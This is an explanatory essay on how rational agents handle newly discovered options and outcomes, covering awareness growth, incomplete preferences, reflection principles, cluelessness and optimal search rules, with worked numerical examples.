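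The method also works if *c* is not the best outcome. If *c* falls between *a* and *b*, she finds the probability *p* at which she is indifferent between *c* and a lottery that gives *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise. The utility of *c* is then *p*. If *c* is worse than *b*, she compares *b* with lotteries over *a* and *c*. For instance, if she is indifferent between *b* and an even chance of *a* or *c*, the utility of *c* is −1.

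She may not be able to judge this so exactly. Perhaps she is sure only that *a* is worse than an even chance of *c* or *b*, and better than a one-in-four chance of *c* with *b* otherwise. The utility of *c* then lies between 2 and 4, and her preferences correspond to a set of utility functions, one for each number in that range. All of them rank *c* above *a*. But a 30 per cent chance of *c*, with *b* otherwise, is now worth between 0.6 and 1.2, so she can no longer compare it with *a*, which is worth 1.

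This largely answers Lancaster's complaint. Even with a hundred old outcomes, one exact judgement would place *c* relative to all of them, since the agent has already placed them relative to each other. But she still has to make that judgement without help from her old preferences. The calculation also depends on expected utility. Karni and Vierø later kept the axiom but allowed agents to value lotteries in other ways. For such agents, the value of an even chance of *c* would not generally determine the value of a 30 per cent chance.

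### Splitting an old option

Many discoveries reveal different versions of an option the agent already had. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Each thinks they can either divide it or fight over the whole fruit. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" therefore covers at least two options, one in which each gets the part they want and one in which each gets the other part.

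London and Mohseni analyse such cases in the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, which treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, whereas Savage kept them separate. The agent can assign both a probability and a value to any proposition. Whether something is a state or an outcome depends on who is choosing. In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

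The value of a coarse option in this framework is the average of the values of its versions, weighted by how likely each version is if she takes the option. If option A has versions B₁ and B₂, then

U(A) = P(B₁ given A) × U(A and B₁) + P(B₂ given A) × U(A and B₂).

Suppose the arborist valued dividing the orange at 10 and thinks she is equally likely to get the seeds or the rind. She can value getting the seeds at 14 and getting the rind at 6, because these average to 10. If she values them at 14 and 12, which average to 13, she must revise the old value. Changing the probabilities would not help, since any weighted average of 14 and 12 is at least 12.

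Once she has valued one version and assigned the probabilities, the rule fixes the value of the other. If she thought the version worth 14 had only a one-in-four chance, the other would have to be worth (10 − 0.25 × 14) / 0.75, or about 8.7. She can assign probabilities to versions of her own act because, before she noticed the difference, she could only commit herself to dividing the orange somehow, and the 10 was the value of that commitment. Now that she can tell the versions apart, she can try for the one worth 14.

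The averaging rule answers Lancaster in a way that invariant risk preferences do not, because it constrains the values of new options before the agent has judged any of them. If the old option was worth 10, its versions cannot all be worth more than 10 or all be worth less. But this holds only if the old value was right. The tenant gave up her old value for buying when she considered that interest rates might rise. To keep it, she would have had to value buying at about 73 if rates did not rise, and she thought 65 was correct.

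London and Mohseni allow for such revisions. They require only that the old value equal the average of the values the agent thinks she might reach by looking more closely. An option can be worth 10 to her now because she thinks she is equally likely to value it later at 13 or at 7. If she then finds versions worth 14 and 12, she revises the 10 to 13 without being irrational at either point. The drawback is that her old value no longer restricts what any particular discovery can show.

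### Coherent extendability

Bradley thinks that rational preferences can be incomplete. People often cannot compare two options or have no need to, and trying would sometimes be a mistake, as when decisive information is about to arrive. He requires that an agent's preferences be *coherently extendable*, meaning that she could add judgements until her ranking was complete without contradicting those she already has.

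Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that a partial ranking without cycles can be completed, but not that the completed ranking will obey the averaging rule. Suppose the arborist prefers fighting to dividing the orange, but prefers each version of dividing it to fighting. These preferences contain no cycle, and she could complete the ranking with the seeds first, then the rind, then fighting, then dividing. But no such completion obeys the averaging rule, because the value of dividing must lie between the values of its two versions. Her preferences are therefore incoherent, even though she has not assigned numerical values to the options.

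Bradley gives a practical argument for requiring that preferences be coherently extendable. An agent whose preferences are not risks contradicting herself as she forms new ones, and is certain to do so if she forms enough. He admits that this argument is not decisive, because she could revise some old judgements when a conflict arose. *Revising incomplete attitudes* applies a similar approach to beliefs and desires together. It uses a set of probability and desirability functions to represent an undecided agent, who regards all of them as permissible.

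Coherent extendability tests the old preferences but does not determine where a new option ranks among them. Bradley's remarks about properties are more helpful. In his example, he wants the pear in front of him because he prefers sweet fruit to sour and believes the pear is sweet. The same reasoning would apply to a fruit he had never heard of until someone described it as sweet. It would give him a reason to want the fruit but not a complete evaluation of it, since the fruit might have other properties he dislikes, just as a sweet pear is less appealing if it is discoloured. This kind of inference fails only when what is new about an option is a property the agent has never had to value.

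### Preferences inside a limited model

Stuart Armstrong starts from the simplified picture of the world that a person has in mind when forming a preference. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples of such preferences, including "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". In Armstrong's account, these preferences exist within a person's internal model, and someone who wants to apply them more widely has to carry them into a larger model.

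Armstrong's first definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the facts about the world into a foreground and a background. For a person deciding whether to walk or run home, the foreground might include how tired she is and whether she will be late, while the background includes Sweden's GDP and the number of deaths from malaria. If she prefers to run, she judges a world in which she runs to be better than one in which she walks, provided the background is the same in both. This judgement holds only while the background stays within what he calls a "reasonable range", so she would have to reconsider if malaria had killed almost everyone.

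Armstrong later marked this definition as obsolete. *Toy model piece 1* explains that it compares only two settings of the foreground, so it cannot express a preference such as "the more people smile, the better the world is". A later version, *Toy model piece #4*, links worlds into chains. If a person thinks that more people make a better world, each world in a chain has one person fewer than the one above it. She can compare any two worlds in the same chain and measure the gap between them in steps. But one chain might consist of versions of an idyllic village, and another of versions of a civilisation spread across the stars. Armstrong considered extending the measure across chains, and concluded that this fails when combining several partial preferences.

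Armstrong's account is a modest but realistic answer to Lancaster. Old preferences apply to a new situation if it resembles the ones the person had in mind, and otherwise she needs a new judgement. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about AI, he warned that things will "go hideously wrong" if a system's model of the world changes while its goals keep their original definitions.

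### Choosing before the ranking is complete

An agent often has to act before she has fully ranked her options. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, object that under orthodox theory such an agent counts as irrational and so gets no advice, though incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life.

Bradley's rule allows the tenant to choose any *undominated* option, meaning that she prefers no other option to it. She may choose the centre or the balcony apartment, but not the park one. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a stricter test, under which the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. Neither the centre nor the balcony apartment passes, because she cannot compare them, so the test rules out every option. Bradley thinks this is unreasonable, since someone who picks an undominated option is already following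 her preferences as far as they go.

She could also restrict herself to options that are best under some completion. For a bare ranking, this excludes no undominated option, because each one is best if she settles every open comparison in its favour. The restriction can matter when the completions have to take a particular form. London and Mohseni explain that the philosopher Isaac Levi considered agents who have several values and do not know how to weigh them against each other. In Levi's approach, the agent considers every possible set of weights. Suppose the tenant scores three apartments for quiet and convenience.

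| Apartment | Quiet | Convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 10 |
| Balcony | 10 | 0 |
| Riverside | 4 | 4 |

The riverside apartment is undominated, since neither of the others beats it on both scores. But its weighted average is 4 whatever the weights, and one of the others always averages at least 5, so it is never best. If it scored 6 for both quiet and convenience, it would be best whenever quiet had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

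A good argument for excluding the riverside apartment is that tossing a coin between the other two would give her an expected score of 5 on each measure. But the argument assumes that she should combine her values by weighting and adding them, and some people reject this. London and Mohseni give the example of Kantian ethics, on which treating a person as having a price violates their dignity. Someone who thinks no weights are permissible has no reason to accept a rule based on what she would choose under each set of weights.

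Someone torn between two values may be able to avoid weighing them against each other by finding a better version of an option she already has. Suppose she is deciding whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. She scores telling at 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, and staying silent at 5 for each. She then distinguishes between telling gently, which scores 9 and 6, and telling bluntly, which scores 7 and 0. If the two are equally likely, their average scores match the old ones. But telling gently scores higher than silence on both values, so she no longer needs to weigh honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability if the agent's expectations allow for it. She may also discover more options and still face the same dilemma.

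### How the order of discovery can change the choice

Suppose the tenant views the apartments one at a time, provisionally reserves the first, and switches only if she finds one she prefers. If she sees the centre apartment, then the park one, then the balcony one, she keeps the centre apartment, because she cannot compare it with either of the others. If she sees the park apartment first, then the centre one, then the balcony one, she ends up with the balcony apartment. She sees all three in both cases. With a complete ranking and no ties, she would end up with the same apartment in any order.

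Neither result is a mistake, since both apartments are undominated. But switching freely between apartments she cannot compare is a mistake, because she could exchange the balcony apartment for the centre one, and then exchange that for the park one, which she likes less than the balcony one. No single completion of her preferences would justify both exchanges, because it would have to rank the park apartment above the balcony one.

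Richard Bradley faces a similar problem over probabilities. He suggests that an agent without precise probabilities can temporarily adopt some to make a decision. Katie Steele objects that if the agent adopts unrelated probabilities at different stages, she can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Richard Bradley replies that the agent can keep the same probabilities until the whole problem is over, though he does not consider the risk of sure loss decisive. In a review of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Seamus Bradley objects to rules that supply a complete ranking just so the agent can choose. He points out that nobody expects a principle of rationality to decide between two equally good options, and he sees no reason to expect one to decide between incomparable ones.

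The order in which an agent evaluates her discoveries can also affect her choice. Suppose the arborist insists on keeping the value of dividing the orange at 10, although on reflection she would value the seeds at 14 and the rind at 12. If she considers the seeds first, the averaging rule requires her to value the rind at 6, so she asks for the seeds. If she considers the rind first, the rule requires her to value the seeds at 8, so she asks for the rind. She can make her choice independent of the order only by revising the value of 10.

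### When a discovery reverses an old preference

A person can keep her old comparisons between lotteries and still change her old comparisons between acts. Discovering a new outcome made the tenant switch from renting to buying. Her switch is consistent with all of Karni and Vierø's original axioms, because she kept her values for the old outcomes and the relative probabilities of the old states.

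By contrast, Karni and Vierø prove that discovering a new act cannot by itself reverse the ranking of the old ones. When an old state splits, the probabilities of its parts add up to its original probability, and each old act leads to the same outcome in every part, so the expected utilities of the old acts do not change.

A new option can reverse someone's ranking of the old ones if it tells him something about them, as in an example of Sen's that Bradley retells. A guest at a party would rather stay for another drink than leave. Then he learns that he could also stay for a satanic ritual, and decides to leave. His ranking changes only because the new option tells him something about the party. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which does not apply here because, in Karni and Vierø's terms, he has also learned about the possible consequences of staying for a drink. The tenant could likewise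 change her mind about an apartment after hearing that the seller has another to offer in the same building, if this makes her wonder why the residents are moving out.

A reversal can also occur when the new possibility affects both options equally. Suppose an investor prefers a bond that always pays a moderate amount to a share that pays either a lot or nothing. She then realises that in a financial crash both would pay nothing. If she maximises expected utility and keeps the relative probabilities of the old states, she must still prefer the bond, because the crash makes no difference to the comparison. But she may have preferred the bond because it guaranteed a payment. Now that it doesn't, she may prefer the share for its chance of a larger gain. Karni and Vierø's original theory rules out this reversal, but their later, weaker axioms permit it.

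Some discoveries strengthen an old preference. Steele and Stefánsson point out that when Iceland chose hydropower over coal, the decision-makers did not consider the effect on the climate, which was one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

When a discovery conflicts with an old preference, coherence alone does not determine which judgement to give up. The arborist preferred fighting to dividing the orange, but now prefers both versions of dividing it to fighting. She could restore consistency by changing her mind about any of these three comparisons. Her best reason for dropping the first is that she made it before she could tell the two versions apart.

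## Taking account of options and outcomes not yet discovered

The tenant has so far dealt with each discovery after making it. But if landlords have surprised her before, she may expect another surprise and want to allow for it now. She has *awareness of unawareness* if she knows there are relevant possibilities she has not thought of but does not know what they are.

### The catch-all

She could add a catch-all row to her original table for "my landlord does something else". Suppose she gives it a probability of 0.1 and scales the other rows down in proportion. Renting beats buying by 62 to 60 on the possibilities she can describe, so these now contribute 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to renting's lead. The catch-all reverses her choice only if buying would be better in that row by more than 18 on average, since 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. She can form a view on this even if the possibility of a sale never occurs to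 her. For example, she might reason that landlords' unexpected actions tend to hurt tenants but not homeowners.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can understand a catch-all meaning "all the other ways the world might be", because that would require some grasp of the full set of possibilities. They prefer a *subjective catch-all*, which covers only what the agent suspects she has left out. It resembles an ordinary vague thought, such as when someone deciding whether to cycle to work allows for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. Unlike the cyclist, who leaves out details she thinks irrelevant, the tenant leaves them out because she cannot supply them.

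Her suspicion that she is missing something has to be a matter of probability, at least in the model used in *Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke, 2026). In this model, an agent knows only what is true, and she knows everything that follows from what she knows. An agent who is missing something does not know even the trivial claim that one of the possible states holds. That claim follows from anything, so if she knew that she was missing something, she would also know the trivial claim and would not be missing anything after all. The tenant can learn from discovering the sale that her list was incomplete yesterday, but she still cannot know that it is incomplete today.

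### A probability and a utility for the unknown

In Karni and Vierø's original theory, agents always believe that their current list is complete, however often they have been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) drops this assumption by adding an outcome called "none of the above". The injured athlete then has nine states instead of four, and he can fully describe only the original four. In each of the other five, at least one act leads to an outcome he cannot describe, so the total probability he assigns to these five states is his probability of meeting an unknown outcome.

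If he then discovers that he might never compete again, that becomes the third known outcome, and "none of the above" now means anything other than those three. He now has 16 states, of which he can fully describe nine. His probability for the unknown may fall, as when explorers mapped a new region and had less of the Earth left to find, or rise, as when the discovery of the structure of DNA gave biologists a sense of how much more there was to learn. It may also stay the same.

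Karni and Vierø want their agents' bets to be possible to settle, so at first they allow acts to pay only in known outcomes. To capture attitudes to the unknown, they then add acts that deliver whatever outcome turns up in a partly described state. An agent's ranking of these acts reveals her utility for the unknown, which is high if the prospect excites her and low if it frightens her.

Suppose the athlete values a return next month at 100 and a return next year at 40. The drug gives him an even chance of each, so taking it is worth 70, while abstaining is worth 40 for sure. If he thinks the drug also has a 0.1 chance of an unknown outcome with utility *u*, taking it is worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × *u*. He should still take it unless *u* is below −230.

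### Solar radiation management

Steele and Stefánsson agree that an agent can give the unknown a probability and a utility, but disagree about what the utility should reflect. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried the technique on the scale needed to combat climate change, and its side effects are mostly unknown.

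A policymaker might prefer to go ahead given every possibility she can describe, and still decline. Suppose that going ahead is better by 10 on those possibilities, which have a total probability of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 belongs to a catch-all for the possibilities she can't describe, and she should decline if she expects going ahead to be worse by more than 40 there. Declining for this reason is consistent with maximising expected utility. An observer who knows her other preferences can also infer her view of the unknown from her decision.

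The same method works within a single possibility. She might divide "severe smog" into "severe smog and no other change" and "severe smog and some other change". She can describe only the first. The method fails if she suspects that every possibility on her list depends on some property she has never considered, because she then has no fully described case to use for comparison.

Karni and Vierø treat the utility of the unknown as a general attitude to surprises. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, call relying on such an attitude a last resort and recommend learning from similar decisions. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin had already proposed a version of Murphy's law for environmental interventions, in which surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lessons can be more specific, for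 example, that surprises after a career change might be moderately good or moderately bad. Learning from similar decisions makes better use of what people know than a general attitude to surprises does, but it gives less guidance where precedents are scarce. A policymaker who compares solar radiation management with volcanic eruptions may reach a different estimate from one who compares it with earlier attempts to control nature.

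### What an agent expects to think later

An agent who expects her awareness to grow may also have expectations about how this will change her mind. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, *awareness reflection*, that links these expectations to her current probabilities. If she predicts that she will become more aware by some later time and that nothing else will happen before then, her current probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might have at that time, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

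In their example, someone deciding whether to go to the beach assigns a probability of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to a catch-all for other weather. She thinks that identifying the missing kind of weather is equally likely to leave her with 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud, or the reverse. Both probabilities average 0.4, so she satisfies awareness reflection. But she is certain that she will come to think one of them three times as likely as the other, which would violate reverse Bayesianism, so awareness reflection is the weaker requirement.

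Steele and Stefánsson defend awareness reflection with a *Dutch book argument*, which uses a series of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her probability for sun will become 0.4. Awareness reflection requires her to give sun 0.4 now on the supposition that this will happen, but she gives it 0.6. A bookmaker sells her three bets at prices she considers fair.

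| Bet | Payment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 if it is sunny and her probability for sun has become 0.4 | $30 |
| 2 | $60 if her probability for sun has become anything else | $30 |
| 3 | $20 if her probability for sun has become 0.4 | $10 |

She pays $70 in total. If her probability becomes anything other than 0.4, she collects $60 from the second bet and loses $10 overall. If it becomes 0.4, she collects $20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers her $40 for a promise to pay him $100 if it is sunny, which is a fair price by her new probability. If it is sunny, the first bet pays her the $100 she owes. If it is not, she neither owes nor receives anything more. In both cases she keeps $60 and again loses $10 overall.

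The argument works only if she has definite expectations about her later probabilities. She must have some idea how what she becomes aware of will affect her view of the weather, even if she can't predict what it will be. Many people facing the unknown will have no such idea. The principle also does not apply if she expects something, such as a mind-altering drug, to distort her judgement.

*Preference awareness reflection* extends the idea to choices. If an agent predicts only that she will become more aware, she should not predict that her ranking of any two acts will change. Suppose she prefers the beach now but expects to prefer staying at home once she has identified the weather possibility she is missing. She should then be willing to pay to rule out staying at home, which would prevent her from acting on a fuller view. Steele and Stefánsson contrast her with a father who has a vasectomy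 while he still remembers the sleepless nights. Binding himself can make sense because he may be better informed now than later.

### Transformative experiences

The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that some choices cannot be made by rational planning because they lead to *transformative experiences*, which teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone without children may be unable to judge what parenthood would be like for her, however many parents she talks to.

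Steele and Stefánsson accept that the change can be this radical, but explain it as awareness growth. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still allows her to function, or realise for the first time that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company. The prospective parent can represent such discoveries with a catch-all and apply a reflection principle to its value. If she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would come to value the unfamiliar part of parenthood at 80, and a 0.4 chance that she would value it at 20, she should value it now at 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. This average assumes she does not expect her probabilities for the possibilities in her table to change.

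Paul could object that she has no basis for the 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she look at people like her who have had children, and at surprises in her own past. A harder problem is that parenthood may change her basic values as well as her awareness. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she should defer only to those future selves she regards as more enlightened, even if she thinks such a self unlikely. This protects the principle, but she must first decide which changes count as enlightenment. If she thinks she will probably become someone whose judgement she does not now respect, her decision is based on a future she thinks unlikely. Their account makes a rational choice possible for many prospective parents, though perhaps not for those who expect to change most.

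### Looking more closely before choosing

An agent who suspects that she has overlooked something can also look for it before she acts. London and Mohseni prove that looking has positive expected value under fairly general conditions. Their agent refines an act by replacing it on her list with two versions of it. They treat discovering an entirely new act as refining a catch-all act.

The theorem relies on their requirement that her old value for A equal the average of those she might reach, which they call the *refinement reflection principle*:

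U(A) = E[*q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂].

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values she will assign to the two versions, *q* is the probability she will assign to the first version if she does A, and E is the average over everything she thinks she might find. She must also think the versions might differ in value.

The higher of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if they differ and both have some weight. The expected value of the better version is therefore greater than U(A). If A was already her best act, she expects to do better by refining it before choosing.

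Suppose she can have a sure 10 or an option worth 9. On reflection, she sees that the option has two equally likely versions, worth 13 and 5, and that she can choose between them. She takes the 13 and gains 3. If the versions are worth 9.5 and 8.5 instead, she takes the sure 10 and gains nothing. The theorem covers only the refinement of the best act because a second-best act may have no version that is better than the best act. When the best act is worth 10, even a split into versions worth 10.5 and 9.5 gains her 0.5.

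One formula in the paper conflicts with this reasoning. Before stating the theorem, London and Mohseni score an act by multiplying its utility by the probability that the agent will perform it. Suppose she has two acts, worth 10 and 9, and is equally likely to perform either. She then splits the act worth 10 into two versions, worth 13 and 7, each with a probability of 0.25. These versions score 3.25 and 1.75, while the act worth 9 scores 4.5, so the formula ranks the act worth 9 above the version worth 13. The theorem and its proof use only utility, so the formula does not affect them.

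The theorem also assumes that reflection has no drawbacks. If reflection gains the agent 3 but loses her 4 in other ways, it is not worthwhile. She also gains the full 3 only if she controls which version she gets. If trying for the 13 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives her the 5, its expected value is 10.6, only 0.6 more than the sure 10. If it succeeds less than 62.5 per cent of the time, she should take the sure 10. The arborist, for example, gains little from distinguishing the seeds from the rind if the baker decides who gets which.

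Reflection can also produce errors. Suppose someone is choosing between two versions of an act, each really worth 10, but thinking about them makes one, at random, seem worth 11 and the other 9. The estimates still average 10, so the reflection principle holds. According to the theorem, she gains 1 by picking the version that seems worth 11, but she still gets 10. She can therefore rely on the predicted gain only to the extent that she judges the individual versions accurately.

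London and Mohseni also consider conflicts between two people. In a small zero-sum game, one player's refinement raises the expected total payoff above zero if play settles on the equilibrium with the highest total. The result also requires some chance that the players' interests will stop being exactly opposed, so it does not apply to chess or poker. In bargaining, both sides expect to gain if they may turn out to want different things. For example, if the arborist wants only the seeds and the baker only the rind, each gets all of what they want instead of half. The bargaining proof assumes that making more deals possible never leaves either side worse off. John Nash's bargaining solution, which the proof uses, does not always meet this condition, so the result is safer as a claim about average gains between people in similar positions.

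### Discoveries that an opponent causes

In a game, an opponent may be able to influence what an agent discovers. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an online essay prompted by concern that AI systems might commit too early, examines this problem for agents who are *updateless*. Such an agent follows the plan that would have been best to commit to at the outset, even if she would now rather depart from it. If she is also *open-minded*, then when she becomes aware of a new possibility, she asks what probabilities she should have started with had she been aware of it, and adopts the best plan still open to her under those probabilities.

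In the essay's example, Alice is playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Her opponent moves first but can predict her response perfectly. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only her opponent swerves. She plans to keep going whatever happens. A normal opponent predicts this and swerves.

She has not considered that her opponent might be reckless and keep going whatever she does. If the probability of this is *p*, a plan of never swerving has an expected utility of −10*p*. A plan of swerving whenever her opponent keeps going has a utility of −1, because a normal opponent will predict it and keep going, as a reckless one would. Swerving is therefore the better plan if *p* is more than 0.1.

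Suppose Alice sees her opponent keep going, thinks of recklessness for the first time, and decides that she should have given it a probability of 0.2. Her old plan is now worth −2, so she swerves. But a normal opponent can foresee this and keep going to make her think of recklessness. Against such an opponent, she loses 1 by responding to the discovery. If she ignored it, no normal opponent could exploit her this way, but she would crash into every reckless one.

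No policy can always be both optimal in advance and immune to this kind of exploitation. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours the plan that is optimal in advance, because Alice would have chosen it if she had been fully aware from the start. A critic in the comments objects that agents would still race to make alarming commitments to change each other's minds. The paper's argument is convincing if Alice should have begun with a probability of 0.2, but weaker if her opponent's behaviour can push her estimate higher than the evidence justifies. A catch-all might have made her more cautious at first, but she would still have had to decide whether to change her plan after the discovery.

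### When the unknown leaves a choice open

The tenant could answer the question her catch-all raised because she knows roughly how landlords' surprises affect tenants. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, cannot answer the corresponding question. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025), he replaces a strategy's single expected value with a version that explicitly allows for unawareness, and argues that this version does not let us compare strategies.

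*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) represents the value of consequences we cannot describe precisely as a range, with a figure for each reasonable way of evaluating them. One strategy is better than another only if it comes out ahead under every such evaluation. Suppose programme A beats programme B by 5 on the consequences we can foresee, while any figure from −100 to 100 seems equally defensible for the difference between them on the rest. A's total advantage then lies anywhere between −95 and 105, so neither programme is better, and the altruist's preferences are partial and do not rank the two. The altruist can still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

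A natural reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to William MacAskill among others, is that unknown benefits and harms cancel out in expectation, because we have no idea which are greater. We would then count the unknown part as zero and favour A. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which are greater does not justify assuming an exact balance, and that discovering one new consequence should change our view of those still undiscovered. He is right that zero is as precise as any other figure and needs a reason. The reflection principles do not provide one, because they apply only to agents who already have definite expectations about what they will later think.

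Others reply that our best guesses need only be slightly better than chance to favour one action. DiGiovanni doubts that they are even that good for consequences on the largest scale, where people have little evidence that their guesses are accurate and have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions. Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve unknown possibilities and rough models, yet we are not clueless about them. For DiGiovanni, we are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary assumptions about what we do not know. This test separates the tenant from someone trying to improve the whole future, but it is hard to apply to cases in between, such as solar radiation management. That has some precedents, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether they are close enough to support an estimate.

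Another response is to change which consequences count. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) describes two theories of "bracketing" that DiGiovanni helped to develop. On the bottom-up theory, the altruist sets aside everyone for whom she cannot tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. If a vaccine clearly helps today's patients but has indeterminate effects on each person in the distant future, she can choose it for the patients' sake. On the top-down theory, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is determinately better. Bracketing gives her a reason to act only if she may leave some people out of the comparison because she cannot tell how her choice would affect them.

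## When to look for another option and when to choose

London and Mohseni proved that, under fairly general conditions, looking more closely before choosing leads to better choices on average if it takes no time, money or effort. But each apartment the tenant views takes up an afternoon, and she could go on viewing them for years. She has to decide when to stop, usually without knowing what she would find next.

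### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed a rule in which an agent sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest payoff that would satisfy her, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. The reference article *Satisficing Behavior* credits Simon with naming this rule *satisficing*. A house seller with an aspiration level of $15,000 accepts an offer of $16,000 without waiting to see whether someone else would pay $25,000.

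Simon expected people's standard for a satisfactory option to rise when such options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. Failing to find one can also make people look for options they had not considered. When Simon gave students and friends a problem whose options included a gamble between a large profit and ruin, they were reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent something safer.

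Satisficing works even for an agent who cannot fully rank her options, because she can set a separate minimum for each thing she values. Suppose the tenant requires a score of at least 4 on both quiet and convenience. Of the three apartments she scored earlier, only the riverside one passes. It scored 4 on each, although Levi's approach excluded it.

How well the rule works depends on the level. Simon showed that someone selling a house who knows the chances of each future offer should accept any offer above what she can expect to get by waiting. Suppose she will get one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and must take the last if she gets that far. On the second day she should accept anything above $15,000, the average final offer. If she does this, she can expect $16,250 on average by waiting past the first day, so on the first day she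 should accept only an offer above that. Simon doubted that real sellers know enough to do this calculation. He thought they start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust.

### The reservation value

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best levels for a wide class of problems. In his model, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize. She knows the cost of opening each box and the probability of each prize it might contain. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

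The *reservation value* of a box is the sure payoff at which she is indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. If she already has a payoff of *z*, opening the box helps only if its prize *x* is larger. Ignoring delays, the reservation value is therefore the *z* at which the cost of looking, *c*, equals the expected gain above *z*:

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and opening the box costs 0.02. The chance of a prize above *z* is 1 − *z*, and such a prize exceeds *z* by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *z*)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when *z* = 0.8.

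With an unlimited supply of these boxes, she should keep opening them until she finds a prize above 0.8. One box in five contains such a prize, so she expects to open five, at a total cost of 0.1. The prize she accepts will be worth 0.9 on average, which leaves her with 0.8 after costs. This equals the reservation value, which, as Weitzman points out, is also what an unlimited supply of such boxes is worth. If each box cost 0.08, the reservation value would fall to 0.6 and she would expect to open two and a half boxes.

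When the boxes differ, *Pandora's rule* is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when her best prize exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Weitzman's example is a company that can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. The figures below leave out the delays and interest in his version, but both versions favour starting with the technology called omega.

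| Technology | Cost | Possible savings | Expected value if developed alone | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 100 or 55, equally likely | 62.5 | 70 |
| Omega | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 28 | 140 |

The company should develop omega first, even though alpha on its own is worth more than twice as much as omega on its own. Omega has a one in five chance of saving 240, and if it does, the company doesn't have to pay for alpha. If the company starts with alpha, it will still pay for omega, because omega is worth trying even after alpha has yielded 100. The expected value is 78 if the company starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha.

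A box's reservation value does not depend on how bad its worst prizes are, because Pandora can always keep what she already has. If alpha's lower result were 0 instead of 55, alpha would be worth much less, but its reservation value would still be 70. So options with a small chance of a very high payoff are often worth examining early.

In Weitzman's model, Pandora knows from the start which boxes exist. He listed "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things the model left out, so an agent cannot yet use its rule to decide when to look for options she has never heard of.

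### Buying, inspecting or discovering

In *Optimal Search and Discovery*, Greminger (2021) added discovery as a separate action. A consumer in this model knows of only a few products. At each step he can buy a product he has fully inspected, inspect one he has heard of, or pay to discover more. Discovering a product reveals some of its features, and inspecting it reveals the rest.

The tenant's search for an apartment has the same structure. Suppose a listing tells her only the area. An apartment is worth 70 to her in a good area and 50 in a poor one, and an attractive interior adds 20. Half of all apartments are in good areas, and half of those in each type of area have attractive interiors. Getting a new listing reduces her payoff by 3, and each viewing reduces it by 2.

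| Action | Reservation value |
|---|---|
| Buy an apartment she has viewed | Its actual value: 50, 70 or 90 |
| View an apartment in a good area | 86 |
| View an apartment in a poor area | 66 |
| Obtain another listing | 74 |

If she already had an option worth 86, viewing an apartment in a good area would give her an even chance of gaining 4. That is an average gain of 2, which equals the cost of the viewing. If her option were worth 74, the same viewing would give her an even chance of gaining 16, so it would be worth 8 − 2 = 6. A new listing has an even chance of leading to such a viewing, so with an option worth 74 in hand, the listing would be worth 3, which equals its cost.

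Greminger proved that the buyer should always take the action with the highest reservation value. She should therefore ignore listings in poor areas, view every apartment in a good area, and buy the first one with an attractive interior. She expects to need four listings and two viewings, at a total cost of 16. This leaves her with 90 − 16 = 74, the reservation value of discovery. If the listings run out, she may go back to an apartment she passed over.

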